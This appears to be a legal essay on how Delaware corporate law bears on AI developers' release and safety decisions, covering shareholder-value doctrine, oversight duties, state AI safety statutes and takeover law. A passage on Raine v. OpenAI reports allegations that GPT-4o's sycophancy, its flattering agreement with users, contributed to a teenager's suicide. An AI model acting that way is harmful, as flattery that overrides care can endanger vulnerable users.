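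A disaster would cost some shareholders more than the fall in one company's share price, because their other investments would also lose value. They may also care about the victims. *Corporate Social Responsibility Through Shareholder Governance* distinguishes enlightened shareholder value from newer proposals that managers should pursue shareholders' welfare in this broader sense. Directors who followed those proposals might count part of H, which a board concerned only with the company's own value would ignore.

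### When nobody knows the probability

A defender of the long-term-value argument can reply that the calculation in the example is far too precise, because nobody can measure how much a delay reduces the chance of disaster. If the directors honestly believed the reduction was 1.5 percentage points rather than 0.5, they would expect the company to gain $15 billion from a delay that cost $10 billion. A Delaware court applying the business judgment rule would not second-guess that estimate, and Trower's reasoning in the Shell case suggests that an English court would not either.

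Legally, this is a good reply. A board with real doubts about a model has discretion to act on them, and it need not prove that the delay will be profitable. But the directors must believe the figure they rely on. If they agreed with the safety staff's estimate of 0.5 points, they could not safely write 1.5 in the minutes.

The required belief also becomes harder to hold as the cost rises. At a company worth $1 trillion, a delay that costs $100 billion has to reduce the chance of ruin by 10 percentage points to break even, and an indefinite pause that costs $500 billion has to reduce it by 50.

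Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. That estimate does not by itself justify very expensive delays, because it is for AI as a whole, while d measures only the difference that one company's delay would make. If a rival would soon release an equally dangerous model, that difference could be close to zero. This may help explain why Anthropic, on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, does not intend to slow down alone, even though its directors are allowed to count harm to the public.

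The same uncertainty protects a board that wants to release the model. If its directors honestly believe that waiting would reduce the risk by only 0.1 points, they can expect to gain just $1 billion from a delay that costs $10 billion, and a court would be no more willing to correct their estimate of the risk reduction.

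## Shareholders who own the whole market

Most large investors own small stakes in companies across almost the whole market, but the long-term-value argument covers only their shares in one company. An index fund, for example, holds shares in all the companies on a stock-market index. If an AI developer's model damages banks, airlines and power companies, the fund loses money on its shares in them. Some lawyers and economists therefore argue that a company can increase its own profits and still leave its shareholders worse off.

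### What a diversified owner stands to lose

The argument starts from modern portfolio theory, which the economist Harry Markowitz set out in 1952. Holding shares in many companies can protect investors against trouble at any one of them, but not against a shock that hits nearly all of them. In Fortune's *this proxy season watch for signs of shareholder not stakeholder primacy* (2024), Sara Murphy of The Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit that campaigns on this issue, argues that companies raise their own value by pushing risk onto others, and that "diversified shareholders end up paying for it in other ways".

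Consider again the developer worth $1,000 billion, whose $10 billion delay would make a ruinous disaster 0.5 percentage points less likely. The delay saves the company an expected $5 billion, so on its own accounts it loses $5 billion overall. Now suppose that $5,000 billion of the $20,000 billion of harm to others would fall on other listed companies. The delay saves their shareholders an expected

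0.005 × $5,000 billion = $25 billion

Investors who own the same percentage of every listed company count both sums. As a group, they gain $5 billion + $25 billion − $10 billion = $20 billion, so a fund that owns 1% of every company gains $200 million.

For these investors, the delay breaks even if it reduces the chance of disaster by about 0.17 percentage points ($10 billion ÷ $6,000 billion). The break-even reduction is a full point for the company and only about 0.05 points for society. Diversified owners are still less cautious than society would want because the other $15,000 billion of harm falls outside their portfolios.

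Diversified owners might also have reasons to oppose the delay. If waiting for the model would cost other listed companies more than $20 billion, these owners would want the developer to release it.

### McRitchie v. Zuckerberg

James McRitchie asked a Delaware court to turn this reasoning into a legal duty. *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024) describes him as a well-known proponent of shareholder proposals. With support from The Shareholder Commons, he sued Meta's directors, including Mark Zuckerberg, who controls the company, and Sheryl Sandberg, its former chief operating officer.

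According to Vice Chancellor Laster's Court of Chancery opinion in *James McRitchie v. Mark Zuckerberg, et al* (2024), McRitchie alleged that Meta kept people on its platforms at the expense of their safety and the wider economy. He relied on news reports about leaked internal documents, one of which found that heavier Instagram use worsened body-image problems for one in three teenage girls. The board had cited $5 billion of spending on safety, but in 2021 alone Meta spent $44 billion buying back shares.

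Institutional investors, most of them broadly diversified, owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares. McRitchie argued that the directors' duty to "the corporation and its stockholders" was therefore owed to people who own shares across the market. He added that the directors had a conflict of interest because they held so much Meta stock. Zuckerberg's shares were worth about $67.6 billion, and outside directors had to own at least $750,000 worth. If McRitchie was right, the directors would have to prove that Meta's whole business model was entirely fair. As a more modest step, he proposed a pilot programme covering only companies large enough to affect the whole economy.

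The directors agreed that they managed Meta to increase its own value, and said that Delaware law required them to. The court therefore had to decide which of two models of directors' duty was correct.

| | Firm-specific duty | Diversified-investor duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directors' goal | The company's own long-term value | The value of shareholders' investments across the market |
| Harm to other companies | Matters if it will also hurt this company | Matters in itself |
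| A director with a large holding in the company | Usually shares the shareholders' interests | Has a conflict of interest |
| Selling the company too cheaply to another listed company | Harms shareholders | May not harm shareholders who also own the buyer |

Laster accepted McRitchie's factual allegations for the sake of argument, chose the firm-specific model and dismissed the case. He acknowledged that no Delaware decision had openly adopted that model, and explained that the point was too basic to need stating: "Fish don't talk about water." Courts seldom rule on arguments that nobody has made, so their silence alone would be weak evidence. Laster had better evidence from earlier cases, in which Delaware judges had reviewed the prices of many mergers without asking whether the seller's shareholders also owned the buyer. They had also treated directors' shareholdings as a reason to trust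 the directors.

Laster traced the rule to the early nineteenth century, when American courts began to treat directors as entrusted with a particular company's capital. On this view, the duty is purely financial. Shareholders "do not entrust their hopes and dreams to the corporation", he wrote, only the money they paid for their shares.

As a trial judge, Laster could not overturn the Delaware Supreme Court decisions that rested on this model, but he considered whether the law should change. He called negative externalities, the harms a business causes others without compensating them, "a serious concern". But he thought regulation was a better remedy than corporate law, because companies that disliked a strict Delaware rule could incorporate in another state. The threats to leave Delaware after the dispute over Elon Musk's pay at Tesla suggest this worry was realistic.

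Laster wrote that directors "can and should" consider their company's effects on the economy, because a company that becomes a pariah by harming the economy will not create lasting value. Under the ruling, however, they may consider those effects only as a means of increasing their own company's value.

Founders who want a different rule can write one into the company's charter. Laster suggested that the charter could restrict the company's purpose or the directors' powers, or state that the directors owe their duties to shareholders as diversified investors. The founders of an AI company could adopt such a clause before selling any shares, so every investor would know about it.

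### Gordon on system-wide risk

Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, wants investors to use their votes to reduce risks to the whole market. Unlike McRitchie, he does not argue that directors have a duty to help those investors. He points out in *Systematic Stewardship* (Gordon, 2022) that an index fund gains little if Burger King improves its restaurants and takes customers from McDonald's, because the fund owns both. It gains much more from preventing a financial crisis like the one in 2007–09, when the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by roughly half.

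Such a fund might therefore back a large bank's managers against an investor who wanted them to take more risk, even if the risk would probably raise the bank's profits. Gordon identifies climate change, financial instability and, more tentatively, social instability as risks that funds should try to reduce. The same reasoning would apply to an AI disaster that damaged much of the economy.

Gordon expects index funds mainly to support other shareholders' proposals, because their low fees leave little money for their own campaigns. One such proposal, at Meta's 2022 annual meeting, called for a report on how the company's pursuit of its own returns threatened diversified shareholders. The board opposed it.

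Gordon also believes directors who go along with such investors are legally safe. His example is the chemical company DuPont, which chose a cheaper way of making Teflon although it knew the pollution would harm people's health. The choice was probably profitable in expectation, but Gordon says corporate law did not require it and would not have made directors liable for rejecting it.

After Laster's ruling, Gordon returned to the point in *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), a post on Columbia's CLS Blue Sky Blog. He agreed that courts cannot force directors to serve diversified investors, but thought Laster went too far in insisting on a firm-specific focus. He argued that boards already accommodate diversified investors. For example, buying unrelated businesses would make a company safer, but boards avoid it because shareholders can spread their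 risk more cheaply themselves.

That fairly describes how boards behave, but it does not settle the harder legal question. Gordon notes that a company may raise its own share price by following diversified investors' preferences, so a board that avoids unrelated businesses can say it is serving its own company. The developer's board in the delay example, however, would need to justify a $5 billion loss to its company by pointing to gains elsewhere.

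Laster said that Meta's charter waiver would not have protected its directors if McRitchie had been right about their duty, because they might then have acted in bad faith by deliberately pursuing the wrong objective. By the same logic, directors who knowingly sacrifice their company's value to help shareholders' other investments could lose the protection of a similar waiver.

### Shareholder welfare

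In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) offer a different reason for a company to give up profit: its shareholders may care about the people it harms. They ask why someone who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 of pollution wouldn't want a company she partly owns to do the same.

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales agree with Milton Friedman that companies should leave charity to shareholders, who can donate the money themselves, but they disagree with him about harm that costs less to prevent than to repair. For example, if shareholders are worried about mass shootings, Walmart might do more by not selling high-capacity magazines than shareholders could by spending Walmart's profits on gun control.

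In their model, each shareholder gives other people's losses a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means that a stranger's dollar matters as much as the shareholder's own. Shareholders take responsibility for the company's harm in proportion to their stakes. They vote for the less harmful option if

weight > profit given up ÷ harm avoided

Suppose a company can earn $150 while causing $60 of pollution, or earn $100 while causing none. A shareholder will vote for the clean option only if she weights others' losses at more than 50 ÷ 60, or about 0.83, of her own. In the delay example, the company gives up $5 billion to spare others an expected $100 billion in losses, so the threshold is 0.05. A shareholder who cared about strangers' losses a tenth as much as her own would vote for the delay, even if she owned no other shares.

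Hart and Zingales want directors to poll shareholders on a few major choices. They intend these polls for questions of preference, not managerial expertise, and the decision to release an AI model involves both. Shareholders could tell the board how much they care about strangers, but most would not know whether a delay reduced the risk by 0.5 points or 0.05. Hart and Zingales also concede that maximising market value might be the best practical rule if shareholders' moral views differ enough.

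They believe directors already have a legal duty to maximise shareholders' welfare, since a sole owner could tell directors to serve her wishes and nobody would object. In the craigslist case, Chandler accepted this for sole owners, but not for a company with another shareholder who wanted a return. Laster describes the duty as purely financial, which is even harder to reconcile with their view.

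### Conflicting portfolios

Shareholders' financial interests also differ because they hold different investments. The table shows how the same delay would affect three investors in the developer.

| Investor | Share of the developer | Share of every other listed company | Effect of the delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founder | 14% | None | Loses $700 million |
| Technology fund | 2% | 0.2% | Loses $50 million |
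| Index fund | 1% | 1% | Gains $200 million |

An investor gains from the delay only if its share of the other companies is more than a fifth of its share of the developer. The technology fund is diversified, but not enough to gain. Directors with a duty to "diversified investors" would have to decide which portfolio to serve. Richard Booth, a law professor whom Laster cites, calls such a duty impractical for this reason. Judges would have a similar problem deciding whether a company's products had harmed the economy as a whole.

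A firm-specific duty does not make the chance of a disaster any easier to estimate, so uncertainty about AI is not in itself a reason to prefer such a duty. But it does mean that directors do not have to guess what else the company's shareholders own.

Fund managers have conflicts of their own. Kahan and Rock (2023), in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs*, note that a large manager runs many portfolios and owes duties to each client, so a campaign that helped its index fund could hurt its technology fund. They expect managers to avoid openly asking one company to lose money for the benefit of other companies in their portfolios. They expect managers to say instead that they are promoting that company's own value, and therefore to achieve little where real sacrifices are necessary.

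Even a successful campaign might fail to reduce the harm. If shareholders forced ExxonMobil to pump less oil, other producers, including state-owned ones, might pump more. In the same way, a rival AI developer could cancel most of the $25 billion benefit of delay.

Diversified investors have an advantage here because they also own many of the rivals and could press them all to slow down. But the same investors could profit if competing companies produced less and charged more, as Kahan and Rock warn in another article that Laster quotes. Gordon replies that preventing an economy-wide disaster benefits everyone, and that each fund manager would decide separately. This is a good defence of votes for safety testing, but a coordinated slowdown among AI developers could raise prices as well as reduce risk.

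Tallarita (2023) adds in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* that index funds bear only a fraction of the social cost of climate change and so have weak incentives to push for ambitious action. In the delay example, other listed companies bear a quarter of the outside harm. Some effects of AI might even benefit a portfolio while hurting the public. For instance, if companies replaced workers with AI and kept the savings, diversified shareholders could gain while people who relied on wages lost income.

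### What a developer's board may count

The board of an ordinary Delaware developer has no duty to consider the $25 billion, and after *McRitchie* a shareholder who sued it for ignoring that sum would almost certainly lose. The directors may consider other companies' losses if those losses would hurt the developer. This could matter a great deal for a moderate accident, because damaged companies might sue the developer or stop buying its models. It matters much less for a disaster that destroys the developer, since shareholders would already have lost their whole investment in it.

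The directors could still argue that caution keeps the support of large investors and makes it cheaper to raise money. They would have to believe this, and the delay would break even only if the benefit were worth at least $5 billion to the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh the full $100 billion of expected harm to others.

Shareholders have more freedom than directors. Unless they control the company, they may generally vote for whatever reason they like, including to benefit their other investments. Index funds could help elect directors who favour more caution at Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia, which have no controlling shareholder, but at Meta Zuckerberg could outvote them.

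## The duties to monitor safety risks and to obey the law

Delaware law requires directors to try in good faith to monitor the company's central legal and safety risks, and it forbids them to break the law to make money. These duties apply whatever the shareholders' portfolios contain, in public benefit corporations as well as ordinary ones.

### The oversight duty

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion do not have to run "a corporate system of espionage" to catch dishonest employees. The Court of Chancery took a stricter view in a 1996 case about Caremark International, a health-care company whose employees had allegedly paid for referrals of Medicare and Medicaid patients. The court said that boards must make sure they receive information about legal compliance, but that directors would be liable only for "a sustained or systematic failure" of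 oversight. Lawyers still call lawsuits over such failures Caremark claims.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and identified two ways directors can breach it. They may utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or they may set one up but consciously fail to monitor it, typically by ignoring the warning signs ("red flags") it produces. Both require bad faith, so a charter waiver does not protect directors who breach the duty.

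*Stone* suggests that a board needs to do little to meet its duty to monitor. The bank AmSouth paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. Two men had used accounts at one of its branches to run a Ponzi scheme. A federal regulator found that the bank's programme against money laundering "lacked adequate board and management oversight". But the board had approved compliance policies and received periodic reports, and the shareholders who sued conceded that no red flags had reached the directors. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit.

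### Why some claims survive

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a 2015 outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers.

According to the complaint, managers received five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014, but the board heard only good news, including that a sanitation audit "went well". A laboratory reported positive results on 20 and 24 January 2014, but the minutes of the 29 January board meeting do not mention them.

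The trial judge dismissed the case. Blue Bell had safety manuals, outside audits and government inspections, so he thought the shareholder was only complaining that the company's controls had worked badly. Leo Strine, by then chief justice, disagreed because all of these measures operated below board level. The directors had no food-safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made little besides ice cream, and meeting regulators' routine requirements did not show that the directors had tried to keep themselves informed.

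In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. The lawyer Patrick Meson summarises the case against the directors in a 2026 guest post on The D&O Diary: no committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board received no regular safety reports, and it failed to act after the first crash. The claim therefore covered both forms of the duty. JD Supra reports that the case settled for $237.5 million.

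Two rulings about McDonald's show how much an oversight claim depends on the response to a warning. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), Vice Chancellor Laster held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, generally within their own areas. Shareholders alleged that the head of human resources had harassed employees himself, that his department had ignored complaints, and that he had not told the board, even after a walkout in 30 cities. Laster let the claim proceed. The law firm Goodwin (2023) reports that five weeks later he dismissed the claims against the directors. They too had seen warnings, but they had responded with new policies and training, so he could not infer bad faith.

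Laster added that an officer with credible evidence of lawbreaking may not ignore it, even if it concerns another department. If an AI company's sales chief learned that the company was hiding safety incidents from a regulator, he would have to report it upwards.

### Breaking the law because it pays

Directors who knowingly let the company break the law for profit are in a worse position than directors who failed to discover it, because intentional lawbreaking is itself bad faith.

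The leading case is the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* (2011). Massey was a coal company whose chief executive, Don Blankenship, thought he understood mine safety better than the government's inspectors. In 2005 he told mine superintendents to "run coal" and ignore requests to do anything else, such as build structures that help ventilate a mine. He wrote days later that he had not meant to put profits ahead of safety. In 2008 Massey pleaded guilty to criminal charges over a fire that had killed two miners, and paid $20 million to settle claims of 4,500 water-pollution violations, or about $4,400 each. In April 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 miners.

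Strine, then a trial judge, found that the shareholders had probably stated a Caremark claim, according to the Delaware Business Court Insider (2011). He reasoned that Delaware charters companies only for lawful business, so directors cannot serve a company loyally by knowingly having it break the law for profit, even if the profit is large and the fine small. This rule clearly limits shareholder primacy, because it applies even when lawbreaking would make shareholders richer.

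The rule is hard to enforce. Strine refused to block Massey's sale to another mining company, Alpha, and the claims against the directors passed to Alpha with the rest of the business. In 2017, the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholders' suit in *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation* because the merger had ended their right to bring it. A shareholder may also struggle to show that the company lost anything when lawbreaking succeeds, although a court could still order the directors to stop.

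### State AI safety laws

A duty to obey the law does little for AI safety unless a law requires safety measures. California, New York and Illinois have now passed such laws for the largest developers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the California and New York rules, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the audit requirement in Illinois.

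| Law | In force | Main requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Hire an independent auditor every year |

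New York's requirements cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and California's framework rule has the same threshold. These laws also bind companies incorporated in Delaware, and Delaware law makes compliance part of the directors' duties.

The most important provision for directors may be SB 53's penalty for large developers that fail to follow their own published frameworks. Suppose a company's framework says that it will not release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon until certain safeguards work. Before 2026 this was a company policy, and directors could depart from it for a business reason. Now a board that knowingly releases such a model before the safeguards work is choosing to break the law.

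The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine alone would do little to deter a company of its size. The bar on profitable lawbreaking adds to the deterrent, because directors who approved a violation after comparing the fine with the revenue would have created good evidence that they acted in bad faith.

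None of these laws requires a state's approval before a release, and a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. A board that finds a promise too expensive can therefore weaken it before releasing the model. SB 53's framework rule also covers only catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it excludes most of the harm that a chatbot might do to one user.

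### Harm to individual users

Lawsuits by injured users partly fill that gap. In *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, the addictive-design case of March 2026, the jury set YouTube's share of the damages at $1.8 million, less than half of Meta's. The plaintiff avoided Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from most claims about their users' content, by suing over design features such as infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications designed to bring users back. The evidence included internal documents in which employees described addiction as a goal of the product.

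The law professor Stavros Gadinis argues in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* that once a jury finds a design unreasonably dangerous, directors can no longer treat the danger as an ordinary business risk. In his view, consumer safety then becomes mission critical, and the duty to monitor in *Marchand* applies to it.

This is plausible for Meta, which faces many similar claims. It also avoids the problem that defeated James McRitchie's claim, because a shareholder could point to Meta's own legal costs instead of harm to the wider economy. But the jury decided only that the companies were liable to one user. It did not consider what their directors knew or whether the directors had breached a duty. A verdict about social media also does not establish that a chatbot is defective.

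*Raine v. OpenAI* is closer to the AI developers' main business, but it rests on allegations. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide filed the suit in August 2025 and amended it that October. They blame features of GPT-4o, including its persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms and sycophancy (its tendency to flatter and agree with users). OpenAI denies responsibility. Gadinis compares the company's alleged refusal to allow more safety testing to the red flags at Blue Bell.

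If that allegation is true, it would help a shareholder, but it does not cover what the directors knew. Managers at Blue Bell kept the bad news from a board that had never asked for it. At OpenAI, a shareholder would need to show either that the board had no way to learn about the dispute over testing, or that it learned and did nothing. Gadinis also writes that the plaintiffs named officers on the theory used in *McDonald's*. That case is only loosely comparable, because it concerned an officer's duty to the company, which a user's family cannot enforce.

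### What a complaint would need

Suppose the safety staff at an ordinary Delaware developer discover in March that a new model gives criminals useful help in attacking water systems. The company releases it in April. In June, attackers use it to cut off several cities' water, and the company pays $2 billion in settlements. A shareholder asks for the minutes and board papers.

| What the records show | Likely claim | Probable result |
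| --- | --- | --- |
| The board had no process for hearing about safety and never saw the results | No reporting system | Survives dismissal |
| The board read the results and approved a release with filters, which failed | Ignored red flags | Dismissal |
| The board learned in May of several attempted attacks and never discussed them | Ignored red flags | Probably survives dismissal |
| The board knew the release would violate the company's published framework and judged the fine affordable | Knowing violation of law | Survives dismissal |

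In the first case, board minutes that don't mention the risk help the shareholder, as they did in *Marchand*. The argument would be strongest against a company that sells little except AI models. Alphabet and Microsoft have many other products, so their lawyers could say that no single AI risk is as central to their business as food safety was to Blue Bell's. Large developers may also have reporting systems already. Gadinis describes a council at Microsoft that reviews AI risks every quarter and reports through the chief executive to a board committee. Such an arrangement would probably defeat a claim that no system existed.

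The second case is the most common kind of failure and the hardest to sue over. The directors need to have received the test results, asked sensible questions and made an honest decision. They do not need to understand how the model works, because the standard is, as Meson puts it, "procedural, not technical".

The shareholder must also still own her shares, which the Massey shareholders did not after the merger. The company must have suffered a loss, and she must show that at least half the directors could not fairly consider suing. In the first, third and fourth cases, the directors' own risk of liability would probably be enough to show this.

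If only the officers were at fault, the shareholder suing would have to look for personal ties between them and the directors. In *Marchand*, the court doubted the independence of a director who owed his career to the chief executive's family. The family had also led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building after him. Directors with similar ties to an AI company's founder would face the same objection.

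SpaceX's shareholders would find it harder to win. The 2025 Texas law that allows ownership thresholds for derivative suits also requires a shareholder of a listed company to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. The last case in the table might meet that test, but a claim that the board merely never asked about safety might not.

### Whether the duty dictates any decision

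Gadinis says that the oversight duty "requires attention without specifying conclusions". The dismissed cases support him. *Marchand* cites a suit over deaths caused by General Motors cars. That suit failed because the company had a system for reporting risks to the board, and the shareholders argued only that it should have had a better one. A suit over Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages failed for a similar reason. An AI company's board that studies a serious danger and then lawfully releases the model has probably met its oversight duty, even if most experts would have waited.

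His description is incomplete in two respects. A board that receives a clear warning of wrongdoing may choose among many responses, but it may not knowingly do nothing. Directors must also comply with statutes, whatever they would otherwise conclude. SB 53 extends this requirement to the promises in a developer's framework while they remain in force. If the company's own safety staff help to write the framework, they may therefore have more influence than any judge over what the directors must do.

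Even where the duty applies, successful claims are rare. Delaware's judges have called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment. But a claim that survives a motion to dismiss can still force a large settlement, as at Boeing, and that risk gives directors a reason to ask for test results. It is less certain that asking makes anyone safer. Massey's directors settled an earlier shareholder suit in 2008 by creating a safety committee that had to report to the board every quarter, and the explosion at Upper Big Branch came less than two years later.

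The duty also protects the company rather than the people it harms. Derivative suits compensate only the company, so the families of Blue Bell's customers and Massey's miners had to bring their own claims. If an AI disaster did far more damage than the developer was worth, a suit against its directors would recover almost none of it, because even rich directors and their insurers could not pay that much.

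Still, the duty can make restraint easier to defend. Once test results reach the board regularly, directors who want to delay a model's release have a record of the danger, which helps them under the business judgment rule. If the release would be illegal, they do not need a business case for delaying it, and a shareholder complaining about lost profit would be asking them to breach their duty.

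## Hostile bids and sales of control

A board can insist on caution only while it controls the company. A rival that wants faster releases can try to buy the company and replace its directors, and a large premium may persuade the shareholders to sell. Delaware courts apply enhanced scrutiny to both takeover defences and sales of control, but directors have much more room to consider safety while resisting a bid than after deciding to sell.

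A merger needs approval from the board and then from the shareholders. A buyer that the board turns away can instead offer to buy shares directly from the shareholders, which is called a tender offer. A bid is hostile if the board opposes it.

### Resisting a bid

The Delaware Supreme Court set out its test for takeover defences in *Unocal Corp. v. Mesa Petroleum Co.* (1985). Mesa, run by the corporate raider T. Boone Pickens, owned about 13% of the oil company Unocal and offered $54 a share in cash for another 37%. It planned to exchange the remaining shares for securities that it also valued at $54 but Unocal called junk bonds. Shareholders who thought $54 was too low had a reason to sell anyway, because if they held out they might get securities worth less than the cash.

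Unocal's directors met for nine and a half hours, and their bankers told them the whole company would fetch more than $60 a share. The board then offered to buy out the remaining shareholders with debt worth $72 a share if Mesa's offer succeeded, but excluded Mesa from the buy-back. Mesa sued over the exclusion and lost.

The court worried that directors who fight a takeover may be protecting their own jobs, so it required them to prove two things before the business judgment rule would apply. The first was that they had reasonable grounds, after a good-faith investigation, to believe that the bid threatened the company. The second was that their defence was reasonable in relation to that threat.

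Directors may consider the price, the timing and the risk that the deal will collapse. The court also allowed them to consider the effect on "creditors, customers, employees, and perhaps even the community generally". This did not settle whether public safety alone could justify a defence, because the court did not address until the following year whether harm to these groups could justify leaving shareholders worse off.

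### Selling the company

*Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc.* (1986) began when Ronald Perelman, the head of Pantry Pride, proposed to buy the cosmetics company Revlon for $40 to $50 a share. Revlon's bankers warned that he would borrow heavily and break up the company, which could bring him $60 to $70 a share. The directors adopted a poison pill and bought back 10 million shares in exchange for notes that restricted new borrowing and asset sales. The Delaware Supreme Court approved both defences as reasonable responses to a low bid.

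As Perelman kept raising his offer, the directors agreed to sell Revlon to Forstmann Little, an investment firm that also planned to sell off parts of it. The sale required them to waive the restrictions in the notes. The notes lost about an eighth of their value, and angry holders threatened to sue. Forstmann then offered $57.25 a share and promised to support the notes' value. In return, the board agreed to negotiate only with Forstmann and to pay it $25 million if the deal fell through. The board also gave Forstmann a lock-up, an option to buy two divisions for at least $100 million less than Revlon's bankers thought they were worth. Forstmann could use the option if another bidder acquired 40% of Revlon's shares.

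Perelman bid $58 and asked the courts to block these terms, and the Delaware Supreme Court did. It held that once the company was for sale, the directors' role changed from "defenders of the corporate bastion to auctioneers", and their task was to get shareholders the best price. The directors had instead protected the noteholders, whose rights were already fixed by contract, and had protected themselves from the noteholders' lawsuits.

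The court also limited what it had said in *Unocal* about groups other than stockholders. A board defending the company may consider them only if this brings "rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders". During an auction, concern for them is inappropriate. Open Casebook attributes the difference to the directors' time horizon. A company that stays independent will need its employees and customers for years, but a board that sells control has chosen a short-term payoff.

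Miller (2023) argues that both decisions fit a general duty to serve shareholders, which is also Strine's view. Stout treated *Revlon* as a narrow exception for companies being sold. On either reading, directors who have decided to sell for cash cannot reject a careless buyer by appealing to long-term value, which is their best legal argument for caution. Shareholders who take cash no longer own any part of the company, so a later disaster cannot reduce the value of their investment.

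### When the duty to seek the best price begins

In March 1989 the publisher Time agreed to merge with Warner Communications through an exchange of shares. Paramount then made a hostile cash offer for Time, which it later raised to $200 a share. Time's directors said the company was not for sale and restructured the deal as a purchase of Warner by Time, so that Time's shareholders did not have to vote on it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Time Inc. Battle*, Paramount told the court that Time's managers had been willing to adjust the company's price to advance their own careers.

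The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for Time in *Paramount Communications, Inc. v. Time, Inc.* (1989). It held that the original merger was not a sale of control, because scattered public investors would have owned the combined company just as they had owned Time. The court also rejected the argument that a cash offer for every share can threaten a company only by being too low. Time's board had reasonably seen the offer as a threat to its long-term plan, and directors, not shareholders, choose the time frame for a company's goals. Ross (2016), a lawyer at Covington & Burling, cites this principle in discussing pressure from activist investors.

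Four years later Paramount was the target, when its board agreed to merge with Viacom, which Sumner Redstone controlled, and resisted a higher bid from the shopping channel QVC. The Delaware Supreme Court blocked the defences that favoured Viacom. LexPlug's case summary *Paramount Communications Inc. v. QVC Network Inc* explains that the merger would have moved control from scattered shareholders to Redstone. Those shareholders could not have sold control again later, so the directors had to seek the best value for it immediately.

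Bainbridge complains in *The Geography of Revlon-Land* that the court's image of directors as auctioneers obscured serious problems in the doctrine. In *Lyondell Chemical Co. v. Ryan* (2009), the court clarified when directors' duty to seek the best price begins and how little it may require of them. Lyondell's directors knew that a buyer was interested but waited two months for it to make an offer. They then approved a cash sale for about $13 billion within a week, after less than seven hours of meetings and without approaching other bidders. The court held that the duty began when the directors started negotiating a sale, not when the buyer's interest became public.

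Because Lyondell's charter waived damages for carelessness, the shareholder had to prove bad faith by showing that the directors had utterly failed to try to get the best price, and he could not. The case also illustrates how a cash sale ends shareholders' financial stake in the company's future. The merged company's American business filed for bankruptcy about a year after the sale closed, but Lyondell's former shareholders had already received $48 a share.

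A shareholder vote can protect directors further. In *Corwin v. KKR Financial Holdings* (2015), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the business judgment rule applies to a completed merger if a majority of disinterested shareholders approved it in a fully informed, uncoerced vote. After such a vote, a shareholder seeking damages can usually succeed only by proving waste. *Corwin* does not cover deals in which a controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest, and it does not stop a court from blocking a deal before the vote.

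### How long a board can refuse

A board has no general duty to accept an attractive offer. Directors do not even have to negotiate, and they may reject a bid in favour of their own strategic plan, according to *Revlon Duties* (2022), a guide by the law firm Faegre Drinker.

One example is Airgas, a supplier of industrial gases. In February 2010 its competitor Air Products offered $60 a share, and by December it had raised the offer to $70, about 60% above the share price before the bid. Airgas's directors believed the company was worth at least $78 a share and kept a poison pill in place. Air Products asked the Court of Chancery to remove the pill and let shareholders decide whether to sell.

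In February 2011, five months after ruling against craigslist's poison pill, William Chandler refused to strike down Airgas's. He personally thought the pill had served its purpose, since shareholders had had a year to study the offer. But precedent let directors protect shareholders from accepting an inadequate price, and Airgas's directors had acted in good faith on the advice of several banks. Another buyer acquired Airgas in 2016 for $143 a share.

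Unlike craigslist's directors, Airgas's directors argued that shareholders would be richer if they waited. An AI company's board can make the same argument for as long as its directors honestly believe it.

### Twitter's sale to Elon Musk

Musk began buying Twitter shares in January 2022 and soon owned 9.2%. In April he offered to buy the whole company, and the board adopted a poison pill. After he showed he had the money, the directors agreed to sell for $54.20 a share in cash, 38% above the share price before his interest became public. When technology shares fell, Musk tried to withdraw. Twitter sued in Delaware to enforce the agreement, and he completed the purchase that October.

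In the Associated Press report *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis thinks Twitter's directors would have had to sell to Musk even if they had considered him "the wrong guy to police the public square". In his view, the offer was so far above their advisers' estimate of the company's value that refusing it would have breached their duties.

By contrast, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo (2023) argue in *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders under the Bus* that Delaware law let the directors keep the poison pill and refuse the offer until they signed the agreement. The directors could have refused, they write, either because the offer was inadequate or because it threatened the corporate culture.

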